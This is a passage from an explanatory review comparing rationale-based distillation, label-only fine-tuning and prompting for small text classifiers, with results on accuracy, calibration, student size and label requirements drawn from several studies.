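Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, but by only 0.2 on customer reviews. When the researchers searched for better training settings, the QQP drop shrank to 4.7 points, so about half of the 9.2-point drop came from the original settings.

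Zhu and colleagues found that rationales helped most where label-only training did worst. They fitted a line to the change in accuracy, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} \approx 0.673 - 0.803 \times \text{Acc}_{\text{labels only}}$$

The paper's equation for the line has a plus sign where there should be a minus. A plus would predict impossible gains and contradict the paper's charts. With the minus sign, the line predicts that rationales help when a label-only model is less than about 84% accurate and hurt above that. This is only a rough guide, because the huge gains on the math tasks strongly influence the slope. A student with a low score also has more room to improve.

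To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the rationales in three tasks with equally long strings of meaningless tokens. The losses disappeared, so the content of the rationales had caused them, not the added length. The researchers also examined 100 texts that only the label-trained student classified correctly. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and merely restated the text in 23. For example, the rationale-trained student classified "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" as a question about an entity, while the dataset's label is *human being*. The same dataset's labeling conventions caused a similar error with the question about Abraham Lincoln in TextReasoningBench.

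The training rationales seemed sound, since GPT-4o rated 359 of a sample of 360 as helpful. A student model can evidently learn the style of good rationales and still write bad ones about new texts.

### Effects on calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the texts for which it reports 80% confidence. Zhu and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the answers into ten groups $B_m$ by confidence and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size:

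$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model is 90% confident on 100 texts and gets 70 right, and 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

Students trained with rationales were better calibrated than label-only students on 12 of the 18 tasks. The improvement was largest on the four math sets and the harder of the two science sets, where the average ECE was 0.506 with labels alone and 0.059 with rationales. Calibration barely improved on customer reviews and got slightly worse on QQP.

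Part of the improvement is probably due to how the researchers measured confidence, as the share of the ten sampled answers that agreed. A label-only student that gives the same answer all ten times counts as 100% confident, so its ECE equals its error rate and is bound to be high on hard tasks. Someone who wants to send doubtful texts to a human could use the label-only student's token probabilities instead, but the researchers didn't compare the two students that way.

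### Answering before or after the reasons

*GenCLS++* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student should answer before or after giving its reasons. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to compare two versions of a sentence from a scientific paper and name the type of edit. They chose this task because it seemed to need more reasoning than their others. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept an example only if R1 answered correctly all three times. In the table, each student is tested in the format it was trained on.

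| Training format | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 82.7 | 81.7 |
| Class, then short reason | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Short reason, then class | 71.4 | 66.3 |
| Long thinking, short reason, then class | 57.4 | 50.5 |

Accuracy fell as the student wrote more before its answer. The three formats with reasons used the same examples, so they are comparable. The label-only student had an advantage because it also trained on the examples that R1 got wrong, which were probably the hardest.

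He et al. then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for a correct label and, when it had to give reasons, for the required format. The label-trained student reached 85.9% accuracy when it answered first and 85.6% when it reasoned first, a difference of about five answers on a test set of about 2,300 items. They call answering first the best method, but the results show only that reasoning used extra tokens without improving accuracy.

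The written reasons also became shorter during reinforcement learning, although the reward did not depend on length. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to drop unnecessary steps. But reinforcement learning could not replace the labeled training, without which the same procedure reached only 62.3%.

### Reasoning supervision by student size

Zhu and colleagues tested students of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and He and colleagues tested only one size. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes. The teacher, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, answered each of 1.3 million general prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on. One copy of each student learned from the plain answers and another from the answers with reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on questions outside math,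 first without reasoning and then with it.

| Student | Multiple choice | Change | Open-ended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.6 → 43.5 | −6.1 | 24.9 → 41.3 | +16.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 65.2 → 65.0 | −0.2 | 37.0 → 60.5 | +23.5 |
| 3 billion | 72.0 → 75.6 | +3.6 | 52.2 → 64.7 | +12.5 |
| 7 billion | 79.1 → 84.2 | +5.1 | 56.4 → 70.4 | +14.0 |
| 14 billion | 82.3 → 90.4 | +8.1 | 66.1 → 74.2 | +8.1 |

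On multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification, the gain grew steadily with student size. The 14-billion-parameter student gained the most despite having the least room to improve, making 46% fewer errors, compared with 24% fewer for the 7-billion-parameter student. On open-ended questions, the smaller students gained more points than the largest, but the percentage reduction in errors showed no clear trend with size.

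The multiple-choice pattern was stronger when the researchers trained the students on 300,000 math prompts instead. Reasoning lowered the smallest student's score on general multiple-choice questions by 14.9 points and raised the largest student's by almost 9. This is a reason to be wary of ready-made math reasoning datasets when fine-tuning a very small classifier.

These gains at 7 billion parameters seem to conflict with the losses that Zhu and colleagues found. Both studies even include Winogrande, a test of which person or thing a sentence refers to. The training may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues gave the student 20,000 labeled examples of the task it would be tested on, while Boizard and colleagues trained on general prompts. A student that has already learned a task's labels may have little to gain from reasoning. The two studies also used rationales from different teachers.

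Reasoning took much more computation on multiple-choice questions because it made outputs roughly 10 to 15 times as long. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers was slightly more accurate than a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning, and its training took about a fifth of the computation. The larger student is useful only if it fits in memory.

### Fine-tuning and prompting in the dementia study

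Taherinezhad and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the labels "AD" and "Healthy", without rationales. For the open-weight models they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives F1 for the impaired class on the 71 test speakers. The reasoning column gives the best test score from any method, which biases the comparison in favor of prompting.

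| Model | Plain demonstrations | Best reasoning prompt | Fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama 70B | 0.79 | not tested | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | not tested | 0.80 |

Fine-tuning beat every prompt on the three small models. For Llama 8B, the margin over the best rationale prompt was only 0.03, or about two answers. For Llama 3B, which got worse with rationales and expert panels, fine-tuning scored 0.11 higher than the best reasoning prompt. Ministral's fine-tuned score in the journal version is 0.77, still higher than its scores with prompting.

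The fine-tuning experiments also allow a comparison between model sizes, which the reasoning experiments do not. Compared with plain demonstrations, fine-tuning raised F1 by an average of 0.08 for the three small models and 0.015 for the two large ones. This difference is uncertain because the test set is small, and the large models started higher. Still, the study supports the abstract's claim of a larger benefit for smaller models better for fine-tuning than for reasoning.

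A fourth small model, MedAlpaca 7B, had an F1 of 0.67 with demonstrations but only 0.06 after fine-tuning, probably because it had trouble producing the label as text. The researchers then added a classification head, a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and outputs one of the two classes directly. This raised MedAlpaca's F1 to 0.82 but lowered the scores of all four other open-weight models by 0.01 to 0.13, so it is worth trying both versions on validation data.

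### How many labels are enough?

The dementia study used the same 116 training speakers and 50 validation speakers for fine-tuning as for its prompting experiments, so fine-tuning needed no extra labels. Anyone who has labeled enough texts to compare prompts carefully may also have enough to fine-tune a two-label classifier.

A set of 116 examples won't be enough for every task. One GenCLS++ dataset has app descriptions in up to 120 categories, so 116 examples would provide about one per category. Rationale-first training can need far more data. On GSM8K, T5 XXL scored 6.3% when trained on 213 of PaLM's rationales, 11.2% with 1,067 and 22.0% with 5,337. With 213, it did worse than when trained on the answers alone.

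If a user has only a dozen or so labeled texts, it makes sense to use them as demonstrations in a prompt, because fine-tuning on them would leave none for testing. Even with 20 test texts, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. The user would still need to label more texts to find out how well the prompt works.

Fine-tuning is sometimes possible even when human labels are scarce, because a teacher model can label the texts. Li and colleagues wrote roughly ten labeled examples per task and had GPT-3 label the rest. A student trained on GPT-3's labels scored 62.7% on CommonsenseQA and 59.8% on OpenBookQA, each within half a point of its score when trained on the true labels. Adding GPT-3's rationales raised accuracy by 2 points on CommonsenseQA and lowered it by 2 on OpenBookQA, so most of the benefit came from the labels.

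Fine-tuning with a teacher requires many unlabeled texts and permission to show them to the teacher. A hospital or government agency that cannot send its documents to an outside company would need to run a large open-weight teacher on its own computers or find similar texts it is free to share. If it can do neither and has only a few labels, it can only prompt the small model. Prompting is also more convenient when the categories change often, since the user can edit the list in the prompt without labeling new examples and retraining the model.
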